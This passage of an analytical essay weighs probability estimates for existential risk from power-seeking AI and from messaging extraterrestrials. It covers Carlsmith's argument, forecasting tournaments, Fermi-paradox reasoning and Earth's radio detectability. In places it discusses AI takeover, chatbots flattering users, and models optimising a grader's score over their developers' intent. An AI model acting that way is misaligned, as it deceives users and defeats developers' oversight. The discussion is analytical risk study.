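| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His doubts are mostly about the third and fifth rows. On the third, he expects developers to have trouble controlling a system's aims, but he also thinks that ordinary testing would expose many problems and that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The fifth row is the step from a trillion dollars of damage to total loss of control. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and damage on that scale would leave humans very far from losing all power. People would probably have had warnings by then and might act on them.

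In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10 per cent, without saying which premises had changed. Events since then have made the first two more likely. Companies compete to sell systems that plan and act for long stretches, so there is little doubt about the incentive to build them. If we set both premises to 100 per cent and leave the other four unchanged, the product is about 10 per cent.

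Carlsmith offers his probabilities as estimates, not measurements. He uses numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" hides disagreement. If a reader lowers his figure for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40 to 10 per cent and accepts the rest, her total is 1.3 per cent. She and Carlsmith then know which step to argue about. This is probably the most useful result of splitting the estimate into steps.

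### How multiplying can mislead

The most common mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. If six steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are independent, all six happen 1.6 per cent of the time. If they all depend on one underlying fact, such as whether AI is easy to control, they could all happen 50 per cent of the time. Carlsmith avoids this mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. But it is hard to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened, and anyone who fails to do so will set the later probabilities too low.

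The number of steps also affects the result. Many people are reluctant to give any step more than about 90 per cent, and at 90 per cent each, ten steps multiply to 35 per cent and twenty to 12 per cent. Carlsmith checked for this effect by cutting his argument from six premises to three, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that the check is weak, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

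A product also covers only one route to the disaster. Carlsmith notes that scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or that a system that falls short of his definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for these routes. Listing what must go right, instead of what must go wrong, can help find missing routes. If a good outcome needs five independent things, each 90 per cent likely, the chance of a bad one is 41 per cent. The same person could find both lists reasonable without noticing that they imply conflicting probabilities.

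A decomposition of the risk from sending messages in active SETI leaves out the risk from listening. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, think listening is more dangerous. They expect human signals to travel no further than a few hundred light-years before people have superintelligent AI to defend them. A harmful message, such as one with instructions for building a hostile AI, could already be arriving from a billion light-years away. Billingham and Benford, who wanted a moratorium on sending, saw no innate risk in listening. If Turchin and Denkenberger are right, such a moratorium would not reduce the larger danger. But the danger from listening exists whether or not anyone transmits, so it is not an argument for sending.

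Multiplying also compounds small errors. If each of Carlsmith's six figures were a fifth too high, the product would be about three times what it should be. Random errors partly cancel, but a gloomy mood raises every figure. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and recent thoughts. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He adds that he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it, which may have influenced him in ways he can't correct.

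### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low probability has a further problem, which *Probing the Improbable* explains. A safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The chance that matters to everyone else is

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*)

*X* is the catastrophe, *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, and P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose a report argues that the risk is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

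| | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and hardly any of it comes from the report's calculation. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

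It is not harsh to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and his co-authors cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Long arguments are especially likely to contain a mistake. One analysis of collider safety took about thirty steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole analysis would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one.

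"Probing the Improbable" sorts the mistakes by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Caballero's misplaced factor of a hundred was an error in calculation.

The weakest number in the formula is P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument fails. There are no data to estimate it from, and someone could use a made-up value to cast doubt on the safety of anything, even dropping a pencil. *Probing the Improbable* answers that nobody can name a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. The formula is therefore useful only where people can describe a plausible mechanism for the harm. Even there, it gives a reason to check the argument rather than a trustworthy new estimate.

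Checking a result with a second, independent argument can help a great deal. If that argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example drops to about two in a billion.

Less extreme estimates barely change. If Carlsmith's argument has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is between 0 and 20 per cent, his estimate of 5.1 per cent changes to between 4.6 and 6.6 per cent. Estimates close to certainty come down for the same reason that tiny ones go up. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of doom, but allows a 10 per cent chance that her argument is wrong and a 20 per cent risk of doom if it is, should be 91 per cent sure.

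Caballero's estimate of the risk from active SETI, with its arithmetic corrected, is about one in 180 billion per message. His starting figure does not measure what he says it does, so we already know that his argument is unsound. The formula therefore gives his estimate no weight and leaves only P(*X*|not *A*), the risk people would have assumed if they had never read the argument.

### The report on igniting the atmosphere

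Scientists who built the first atomic bombs faced the same problem. Some worried that the heat of an explosion might fuse nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calculations showed that a nuclear bomb could not produce the necessary conditions. Three Manhattan Project scientists summarised these calculations in a 1946 report, a year after the first bombs exploded.

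The report compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy into the hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air would radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where the physics was uncertain, the scientists deliberately assumed the more dangerous value, for example by exaggerating how readily nitrogen nuclei react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

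The report notes with concern that the ratio of energy losses to gains shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at its lowest. But only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much, and even then, collisions between electrons and light would remove additional energy. The report concludes that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely". It also calls for further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence poor.

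The scientists gave no probability. They reduced the chance that a flaw would matter by exaggerating the danger and by finding a further obstacle in case the main one failed. But they could not rule out a mistake about something they had not thought of.

In 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos made a mistake of that kind. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. An equally large error in the ratio of losses to gains would have eliminated a margin of 1.6, though only at temperatures that no planned bomb could produce.

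The scientists of 1946 could compare energy gains with losses because they had a well-tested theory of how hot gas radiates. A safety argument about AI would have to rely on much less, because nobody has a comparable theory of which aims a system will get from training.

### What forecasters expect

The largest attempt to get such probabilities from people with relevant skills is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its results. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts, explained them, and tried to change each other's minds. They could earn money for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what the others would say.

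The figures for AI come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and those for all causes come from the organisers' post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
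| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. They disagreed partly about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when assuming that such AI exists by 2070. That would put their estimate at 1.5 per cent or more, about half the experts' median.

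The experts were not a random sample. Readers who commented on the announcement pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Another commenter noted that, in a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave their answers as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the answer format probably affected them less, but nobody had tested how much less.

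In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared short-term forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions with what had happened. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

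The check weakens the superforecasters' case to the extent that their low figures depended on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how worried people were about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. A good short-term record is therefore little help in deciding whose figure for 2100 to believe.

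Surveys reach many more people but require less work from each. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of these figures reflect the wording more than a settled opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since set up a panel of 339 experts whom it questions regularly about the future of AI.

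Active SETI has no well-known equivalent of the tournament or the surveys, and the published estimates come from individual authors. Turchin and Denkenberger, for example, rank the dangers by their own reasoning rather than by polling. They put the chance of an alien arrival this century at about 1 in 40 million, by treating every century of Earth's history as equally likely to be the one when aliens arrive. This method might work for an arrival unrelated to anything we do, but it cannot measure the risk of sending a message, because opponents fear that the message would cause the visit.

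A forecasting tournament on active SETI would be easy to organise but hard to learn from. Forecasters could be scored on questions about telescopes or newly found planets, but skill at those questions would be little evidence of skill at predicting how an ETI would behave. The results could still show whether astronomers, historians and superforecasters disagree about detection, hostility, or what a distant civilisation could do.

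### Are these probabilities fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that wants to impose costly restrictions owes people a justification they can examine. They think a probability could provide one if it came from counting similar past events, as an insurer does, from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path, or from the judgement of people with proven forecasting skill. For extinction by AI, they argue, there is no suitable reference class and no such theory, and nobody can show skill at predicting such an event. They conclude that the available estimates are personal opinions that look more precise than they are.

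A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event never happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01 per cent gets a penalty of almost zero. Their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, but the difference in their scores would be too small to notice among scores on ordinary questions. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wildly wrong about rare disasters.

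A year earlier, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defended the use of rough numbers. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. The engineers had no large set of trials to calculate a probability from either. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and governments likewise have to decide what to do about AI, because doing nothing is also a choice. Carlsmith similarly says that we often bet on the future when we act, even if nobody states the odds.

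This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing to give a number avoids the problem. A government that leaves AI alone is acting as if the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for that than its critics have for a high one. But the comparison with *Challenger* makes the numbers look more reliable than they are. The engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and knew how cold affected rubber, whereas nobody has seen the early stages of an AI takeover in comparable detail.

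How much the estimates' unreliability matters depends on the policy. Suppose a government would require outside tests of powerful models if the risk of extinction this century were above 0.1 per cent, but would halt development only if it were above 2 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and the experts' estimate of 3 per cent are both high enough to justify the tests, so the government need not decide whom to believe. Only the experts' estimate is high enough to justify a halt, so the government would have to decide, and neither the tournament nor the later check gives it a good way to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest when somebody uses a single estimate to justify a drastic measure. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

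*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If even the tiniest chance of an enormous loss justified a ban, people could demand a ban on almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for disaster from AI are far from tiny. Opponents of active SETI cannot give the same reply, because they have no comparable estimates. They would first have to show that the chance of a message leading to disaster is large enough to take seriously.

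## Evidence that could change estimates for active SETI

Opponents of active SETI could make their case with evidence that an ETI lives near enough to receive a message, that sending one makes Earth easier to find, and that contact would do harm. Astronomers have learned much about how visible Earth is and a little about how common ETIs are. They know almost nothing about how contact would turn out, and some writers think this cannot change until a search finds an ETI.

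### What decades of silence show

In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligence at each one should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has found any. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the puzzle to multiplying best guesses. In its example, a star has a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, and each condition's probability is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred, and the chance of it having none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Letting each probability vary across its range raises that chance to 21 per cent, because several of the probabilities will sometimes be tiny together.

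"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts ranges instead of single guesses into Drake's equation. The widest range by far is for how often life begins, where the paper estimates that current knowledge leaves at least 200 powers of ten of uncertainty. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy comes out at 27 million, but there is a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it. The average is so high because a few possibilities have very large numbers of civilisations. Using it to estimate the risk of sending a message can therefore mislead. For a signal that covers a millionth of the galaxy, the average implies 27 civilisations within range, even though there is about an even chance that the galaxy has none besides ours.

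The failure of radio searches should change the 52 per cent estimate very little, because a search of relatively few stars would probably find nothing even if the galaxy had many civilisations. Suppose that 10,000 civilisations, Drake's later estimate, are spread at random among the galaxy's 300 billion stars. A perfect search of 1,000 stars would find nobody 99.997 per cent of the time. With 100 million civilisations, it would still find nobody 72 per cent of the time.

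Sandberg and colleagues worked out how several kinds of absence would change their estimates:

| Observation | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
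| No civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row makes by far the largest difference and is also the easiest to dispute. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They still reject the conclusion that we are alone, because people have barely looked for traces of past visits. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, point out that visitors need not stay. For decades people have been able to fly to any part of the Earth within days, yet most spots on its surface show no obvious sign of them. Sandberg and colleagues also allow for the possibility that astronomers would fail to recognise an ETI if they saw one. In that case the right figure lies between the first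 row and the row for the relevant observation.

Wright and colleagues measured how much searching people have done. A signal could come from any direction and distance, at any frequency, strength and time, so they defined a search space with each of these as a dimension. By 2018, the fraction of that space covered by the large radio searches was about the same as the fraction of the Earth's oceans that would fill a large hot tub or small swimming pool. One of those searches could not have ruled out megawatt transmitters placed a light-year apart throughout space, which is much closer together than the stars. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) converts a 2010 estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues to about 0.4 litres of seawater. That figure could be as low as about a drop or as high as 2,100 litres, depending on how long transmitters last.

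These comparisons probably make the searches look worse than they are. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the comparisons weight every part of the search space equally, although much of it may have little or no chance of containing a signal. But nobody knows which parts those are, so the silence is still weak evidence.

When evidence is this weak, the prior matters a lot. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), the astronomer Brian Lacki derives a prior from our ignorance of how many conditions intelligence requires. If it requires ten, and each has an even chance of holding, then one suitable planet in 1,024 produces intelligence. If it requires a hundred, about one in 10³⁰ does. A prior could also express this ignorance by treating every power of ten as equally likely, down to the smallest probability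 that physics allows. That prior would put the chance of aliens in the observable universe at about 1 in 10¹²². No discovery could overcome it, since even someone who met an alien would have to conclude that she was hallucinating.

Lacki therefore spreads his confidence roughly evenly over the size of the exponent (1, 10, 100 and so on), so that evidence can still change his estimate. He gets an 18 per cent chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, and between 1.4 and 47 per cent under other assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues started from 62 per cent for the same probability. The two figures differ because they come from different ways of describing the same ignorance, and neither is a measurement.

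Both figures also cover far more space than any message will reach. A civilisation in another galaxy could not hear from us for millions of years. Even if our galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, the chance that one lives at a particular star is about 1 in 30 million, unless civilisations spread from star to star. Evidence that civilisations are rare lowers the expected harm and expected benefit of a message in the same proportion.

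### Recent searches and the claim about K2-18b

The best-known recent claim of life elsewhere concerns K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away. In 2025 astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported signs of dimethyl sulfide in its atmosphere. On Earth this gas comes overwhelmingly from marine life, mostly plankton. Vidal and colleagues call it highly speculative to infer life from the gas, because chemists have proposed ways for it to form without life. Two observatories have searched K2-18b for artificial signals and found no good candidates.

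A confirmed case of life that began independently of ours would be much stronger evidence than any radio search so far. In Sandberg and colleagues' calculation, most of the chance that we are alone comes from the possibility that life almost never begins. If life began on every habitable planet and the other ranges in the calculation stayed the same, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would fall from 52 to about 10 per cent. One such case would make the extremely low rates hard to believe, though it would not show that life begins everywhere.

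At present, the silence mainly suggests that life is rare, and it barely changes Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of how long civilisations last. If astronomers knew that life was common, the silence would be stronger evidence against the steps after life begins, including long survival. Both a conversation and an attack would be less likely if civilisations were short-lived.

Searches for extraterrestrial technology continue to find nothing. *Breakthrough Listen* (2025) describes a search for signals from 27 planets as they passed behind their stars, when any transmission from the planet should cut out. The search could have detected a transmitter as powerful as the Arecibo radar at 59 per cent of them, but only if it was pointing at Earth. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) proposes looking instead for the combined radio glow of all the technology on a planet.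 Astronomers would have to distinguish this glow from distant galaxies and other faint natural sources. If they learn to, finding no such planets nearby would be more informative than the present silence, because detection would not depend on anybody aiming a beam at us.

### How far away Earth is detectable

The distance at which a listener can detect a signal depends on the transmitter's power, how tightly it focuses the beam, and how narrow a band of frequencies it uses. A narrow band helps because the receiver picks up less noise. A detailed message needs a wider band, so a single tone from the same dish can be detected much farther away.

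Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated these distances in 2013 for a listener with a square kilometre of antenna. In *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), Sheikh, Huston and colleagues asked how far away people could detect a copy of the Earth with instruments they already have or are developing. They assumed a radio receiver with about a thirtieth of the collecting area used in the 2013 calculation.

| Sign of technology | Range in light-years (2013) | Range in light-years (2025) |
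|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 200,000 | 12,000 |
| American missile-warning radar | 60,000 | – |
| Evpatoria transmitter, narrow band | 20,000 | – |
| NASA's Deep Space Network | – | 65 |
| Television carrier waves | 50 | – |
| Nitrogen dioxide from engines and power stations | – | 5.7 |
| Arecibo radar, wide band | 4.5 | – |
| Mobile phone networks | 0.03 | 4 |
| Lone Signal message | 1.5 | – |
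| City lights | – | 0.04 |

(The 2013 figure for mobile phones also includes the wide-band part of television signals.)

The largest figures are for how far a signal could travel before it became too faint to detect, but no signal has had time to travel that far. A radar pulse from 1975 is now about 51 light-years away. Observers in most of the galaxy could not yet have detected our technology by radio, however good their telescopes are.

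Sheikh and colleagues' figure for the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to talk to distant spacecraft, looks much too low. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) gives the usual power and focus of the network's largest dishes, which together make a beam as bright as a 420-gigawatt transmitter radiating equally in every direction. Sheikh and colleagues used less than one gigawatt, although they assumed a transmitter with twenty times the input power. Putting 420 gigawatts into their formula gives a range of well over 1,000 light-years. Fan and colleagues give only about 23 light-years because they assume a less sensitive telescope and a signal spread over a much wider band. Any estimate of how far away Earth is detectable therefore depends heavily on the assumed observer.

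Researchers also disagree about airport radar. Haqq-Misra and colleagues left it out because each radar is weak. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025), preliminary results suggest that the world's airport radars together produce a signal that a large telescope could detect from 200 light-years away. Sheikh and colleagues had judged that such radars would have a shorter range than the Deep Space Network.

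Detection also depends on where the listener is and when it listens. Fan and colleagues examined twenty years of the Deep Space Network's schedules and found that its beams had covered about 15 per cent of the sky. Most beams pointed along the plane in which the planets orbit, where the spacecraft are. An observer who saw Earth and Mars line up, and listened at that moment, had a 77 per cent chance of catching a transmission. For an observer in a random direction at a random time, the chance was about 1 in 500,000. Television signals are far fainter, but each station's carrier wave sweeps across most of the sky twice a day.

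### Is it too late to hide?

Nobody can call back the signals that have already left, so Vakoch and Shostak are right that Earth cannot become invisible. For their argument to work, however, a new message must also add almost nothing to the chance that a given civilisation notices us. That added chance is

(chance it would otherwise miss us) × (chance it notices the message)

If a civilisation at the target star is 90 per cent likely to notice Earth anyway, a message with an even chance of success raises the chance of detection by only 5 percentage points. The same message adds nearly 50 points if the civilisation would otherwise almost certainly miss Earth.

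Most past messages were too brief or faint to add much to Earth's detectability. But Haqq-Misra and colleagues note that a continuous narrow-band broadcast from a dish like Arecibo or Evpatoria would far exceed television's range in the direction of its beam. Television signals will reach a star 500 light-years away before any new message does, but they will be too faint for the square-kilometre receiver they assume, and a radar beam may never have pointed that way. A strong message repeated for decades could be the only sign of technology received there. Such a message might also stand out more over time, because digital television puts less power into carrier waves and more communication now goes through cables.

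*Reworking the SETI Paradox* answers that Earth's oxygen, pollution, radar and messages differ only in degree as signs of life and technology, so a critic who fears messages should worry about the others as well. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks all visibility is unacceptable. But it does not show that a particular increase in visibility is small, and some differences in the table above are as large as a factor of several million.

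Vakoch and Shostak could make a better argument from the listener's abilities. A civilisation that can do harm across many light-years probably also has enormous telescopes, so it is the most likely to have noticed us already. Civilisations that would need a message to find us are more likely to have abilities like ours, and we could not harm anyone at that distance. This reduces the risk that a message adds, but not to zero, because a very capable civilisation might not be watching the Sun, and one that is harmless when the message arrives could become dangerous later.

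Vakoch's own reason for sending messages makes it harder for him to argue that a message changes nothing if aliens can already detect our leakage. Vidal and colleagues report his suggestion that aliens may already know about us but will not transmit until we deliberately make contact. If so, a message could change what a civilisation does even if it has already detected our leakage, and it could prompt a harmful response that the leakage did not.

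Iván Almár's San Marino Scale is meant to measure exposure directly. It scores a transmission from 1 to 10 on its strength compared with the Sun and on how much it was meant to communicate. According to Centauri Dreams, Almár and Paul Shuch gave the Arecibo message an 8, the Evpatoria messages a 7 and ordinary planetary radar a 6. This order makes sense if aliens respond to content, but it is misleading as a measure of visibility alone, because a radar tone from Arecibo is at least as easy to detect as a message from the same dish. A website that invites aliens to get in touch scores 4, although it sends no signal to the stars.

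The evidence supports Vakoch and Shostak about most of the messages people have sent so far, but not about a powerful transmitter that would run for decades, which is the kind of project that could get a reply.

### The claim that only a detection could tell

None of this evidence shows whether contact would be good or bad. In 2012, the astronomer Alan Penny argued that contact could do enormous good or destroy us, and that nobody can tell which until somebody detects an ETI. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* uses this claim to argue against a moratorium. If no research can show whether messages are safe, a ban that lasts until people know more will last until a search succeeds.

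In support, *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* offers the proof described earlier, which relies on the halting problem. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a program can judge contact. It takes in any information people have, from astronomy to sociology, and either stays undecided or reaches a verdict of benefit or harm.
2. Build a second program that runs the first one and stops as soon as it reaches a verdict.
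3. Whether the second program ever stops is a case of the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Therefore the first program cannot exist.

The third step does not follow, because some cases of the halting problem are easy to answer. For example, a program that adds 2 and 2 and then stops obviously halts. A valid proof would have to turn every possible program into a question about aliens, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

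Undecidability also concerns infinite families of questions, such as whether each possible program stops, rather than a single yes-or-no fact. A single question is always decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer. We do not know which program is correct, but this is ordinary ignorance, which evidence can reduce.

The proof would also show too much if it worked. None of its steps depends on any fact about aliens, so the same steps would show that no engineer can judge whether a bridge will stand. The proof would rule out a verdict even if the information in step 1 included a long conversation with an ETI, yet the paper concludes that only a detection could settle the matter.

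Even without the proof, Penny's claim is plausible if it means that nobody can be certain in advance. But people rarely need certainty to act. A doctor who can't prove a diagnosis still orders tests that could raise or lower its probability. Evidence could likewise change the probability that contact would do harm without settling the question.

We already have a little evidence. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation uses more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and nobody seems to have settled the Earth. Both observations are evidence against the existence of civilisations that expand as fast as they can, which would also be the most able to reach us. They are almost no evidence against the existence of quiet civilisations, whether peaceful or hostile.

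### The dark forest

Some people read the silence as a warning. Vidal and colleagues describe an argument from game theory called the "Dark Forest", after a novel by Liu Cixin. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a mistake could mean annihilation. If that danger outweighs anything a civilisation could gain from contact, its best strategy is to stay silent and immediately attack anyone it detects. When every civilisation follows this strategy, none can do better by changing its own behaviour, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

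The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the danger outweighs every possible gain. It also assumes that an attack would be safe for the attacker, which distance makes doubtful. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* describes a hypothetical ETI a thousand light-years away that receives one of our messages. By then humanity could have died out, or settled the nearest twenty star systems and armed itself. The attacker's information about us would be a thousand years old, and its weapon would need at least another thousand years to arrive. If anyone survived, the attacker would have made an enemy and perhaps revealed its position.

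The silence fits an empty galaxy and a dark forest, where every civilisation hides, equally well. It therefore can't help us choose between them, though it makes both more likely compared with a galaxy full of civilisations that broadcast. Someone who thought an empty galaxy a hundred times as likely as a dark forest before the searches began should still think so now.

### What a detection would reveal

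A detection would show that at least one ETI has existed, and probably where. It might also show roughly how powerful the ETI's technology is and whether it has spread to more than one star. These facts would help us estimate what the ETI could do to us, but they would be much weaker evidence of what it would want to do.

Sheikh and colleagues imagine how outsiders might interpret the Earth. Outsiders could mistake the planetary radar we use to study asteroids and planets for messages to spacecraft. Rapidly rising pollution could look like reckless industry or a deliberate project to change the atmosphere. The recovery of the ozone layer might suggest that someone on Earth had noticed the damage. A distant astronomer could not learn from any of these signs whether humans would welcome visitors or attack them, and we would have the same trouble with signs of alien industry.

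A friendly message would be only slightly better evidence. Suppose 90 per cent of the well-meaning civilisations that write to us send friendly messages, and 60 per cent of the hostile ones do the same to deceive us. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 50 per cent probability that the sender is well-meaning to 60 per cent.

Vidal has suggested that civilisations might exchange large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because conversation by radio would be so slow. Billions of people could then question an alien chatbot for years without waiting for another message, which would give them far more to check for lies and contradictions than a short greeting would. But the senders would have chosen what the chatbot knew and how it answered, and running it would carry the danger that Turchin and Denkenberger see in any alien program.

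An ETI's conduct would be more convincing evidence of its intentions than its words. If it had clearly been able to harm us for a century and had not done so, that would be real evidence of restraint, since a hostile civilisation would have had little reason to wait. Penny therefore underestimates what people can learn before a detection and overestimates what they would learn from one.

### Findings that would move the estimate

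The table lists some possible findings and the direction in which each would move two estimates. The second column is for the added chance that a message leads to contact, and the third is for the chance that contact, if it happens, does harm. The directions are judgements and do not come from any one source.

| Possible finding | Added chance of contact | Chance that contact does harm | Reason |
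|---|---|---|---|
| Life that began independently on another planet | Up | Little change | Very low rates for the origin of life become hard to believe |
| Far more sensitive searches find no leakage from nearby planets | Down | Little change | Fewer neighbours are likely to exist, whether kind or hostile |
| Leakage from a planet near the Sun | Up sharply for messages sent there | Little change | It shows that somebody exists but not what they want |
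| Records show that strong radar beams have already swept a target star | Down | Little change | Anyone there has had an earlier chance to notice us |
| Earth's leakage fades over the coming decades | Up | Little change | A message stands out more |
| Signs of engineering around several neighbouring stars | Up | Up, though benefits could grow too | The builders can probably travel between stars |
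| Good evidence that no probe can survive a fast journey between stars | Little change | Down | Harm would have to come by slow travel or by radio |
| A friendly message addressed to Earth | Unclear, since the sender already knows we are here | Slightly down | Hostile senders could write the same words |
| A century of harmless conduct by an ETI that could reach us | Little change | Down | It had the opportunity to do harm and did not take it |

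## Evidence that could change estimates for AI

AI researchers can build something like a small version of the systems they worry about and see how it behaves, which nobody can do with an alien civilisation. They can save copies of a model at several stages of its training and compare them, or deliberately give a model a fault to check whether their tests detect it. If a dangerous kind of AI is on the way, people may already be able to study its precursors.

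An alarming result is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more probable if the danger is real than if it is not. Here "the danger is real" means that more capable successors of today's systems, built by roughly today's methods, would probably take power from people permanently. Plenty of bad behaviour would turn up in either case. For example, chatbots that learn from users' ratings would flatter people even if the danger were not real, because people reward flattery, so finding flattery should hardly change anyone's estimate.

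If an alarming result would raise someone's estimate of the danger from AI, a reassuring result must lower it. Suppose someone puts the danger at 20 per cent and thinks an experiment is equally likely to give an alarming or a reassuring result. If the alarming result would raise their estimate to 25 per cent, the reassuring one must lower it to 15, because the two must average out to their present estimate. If the reassuring result would leave the estimate at 20 per cent, it should already be 22.5 per cent.

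### Following the grader

Developers shape many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something else or when the task isn't graded.

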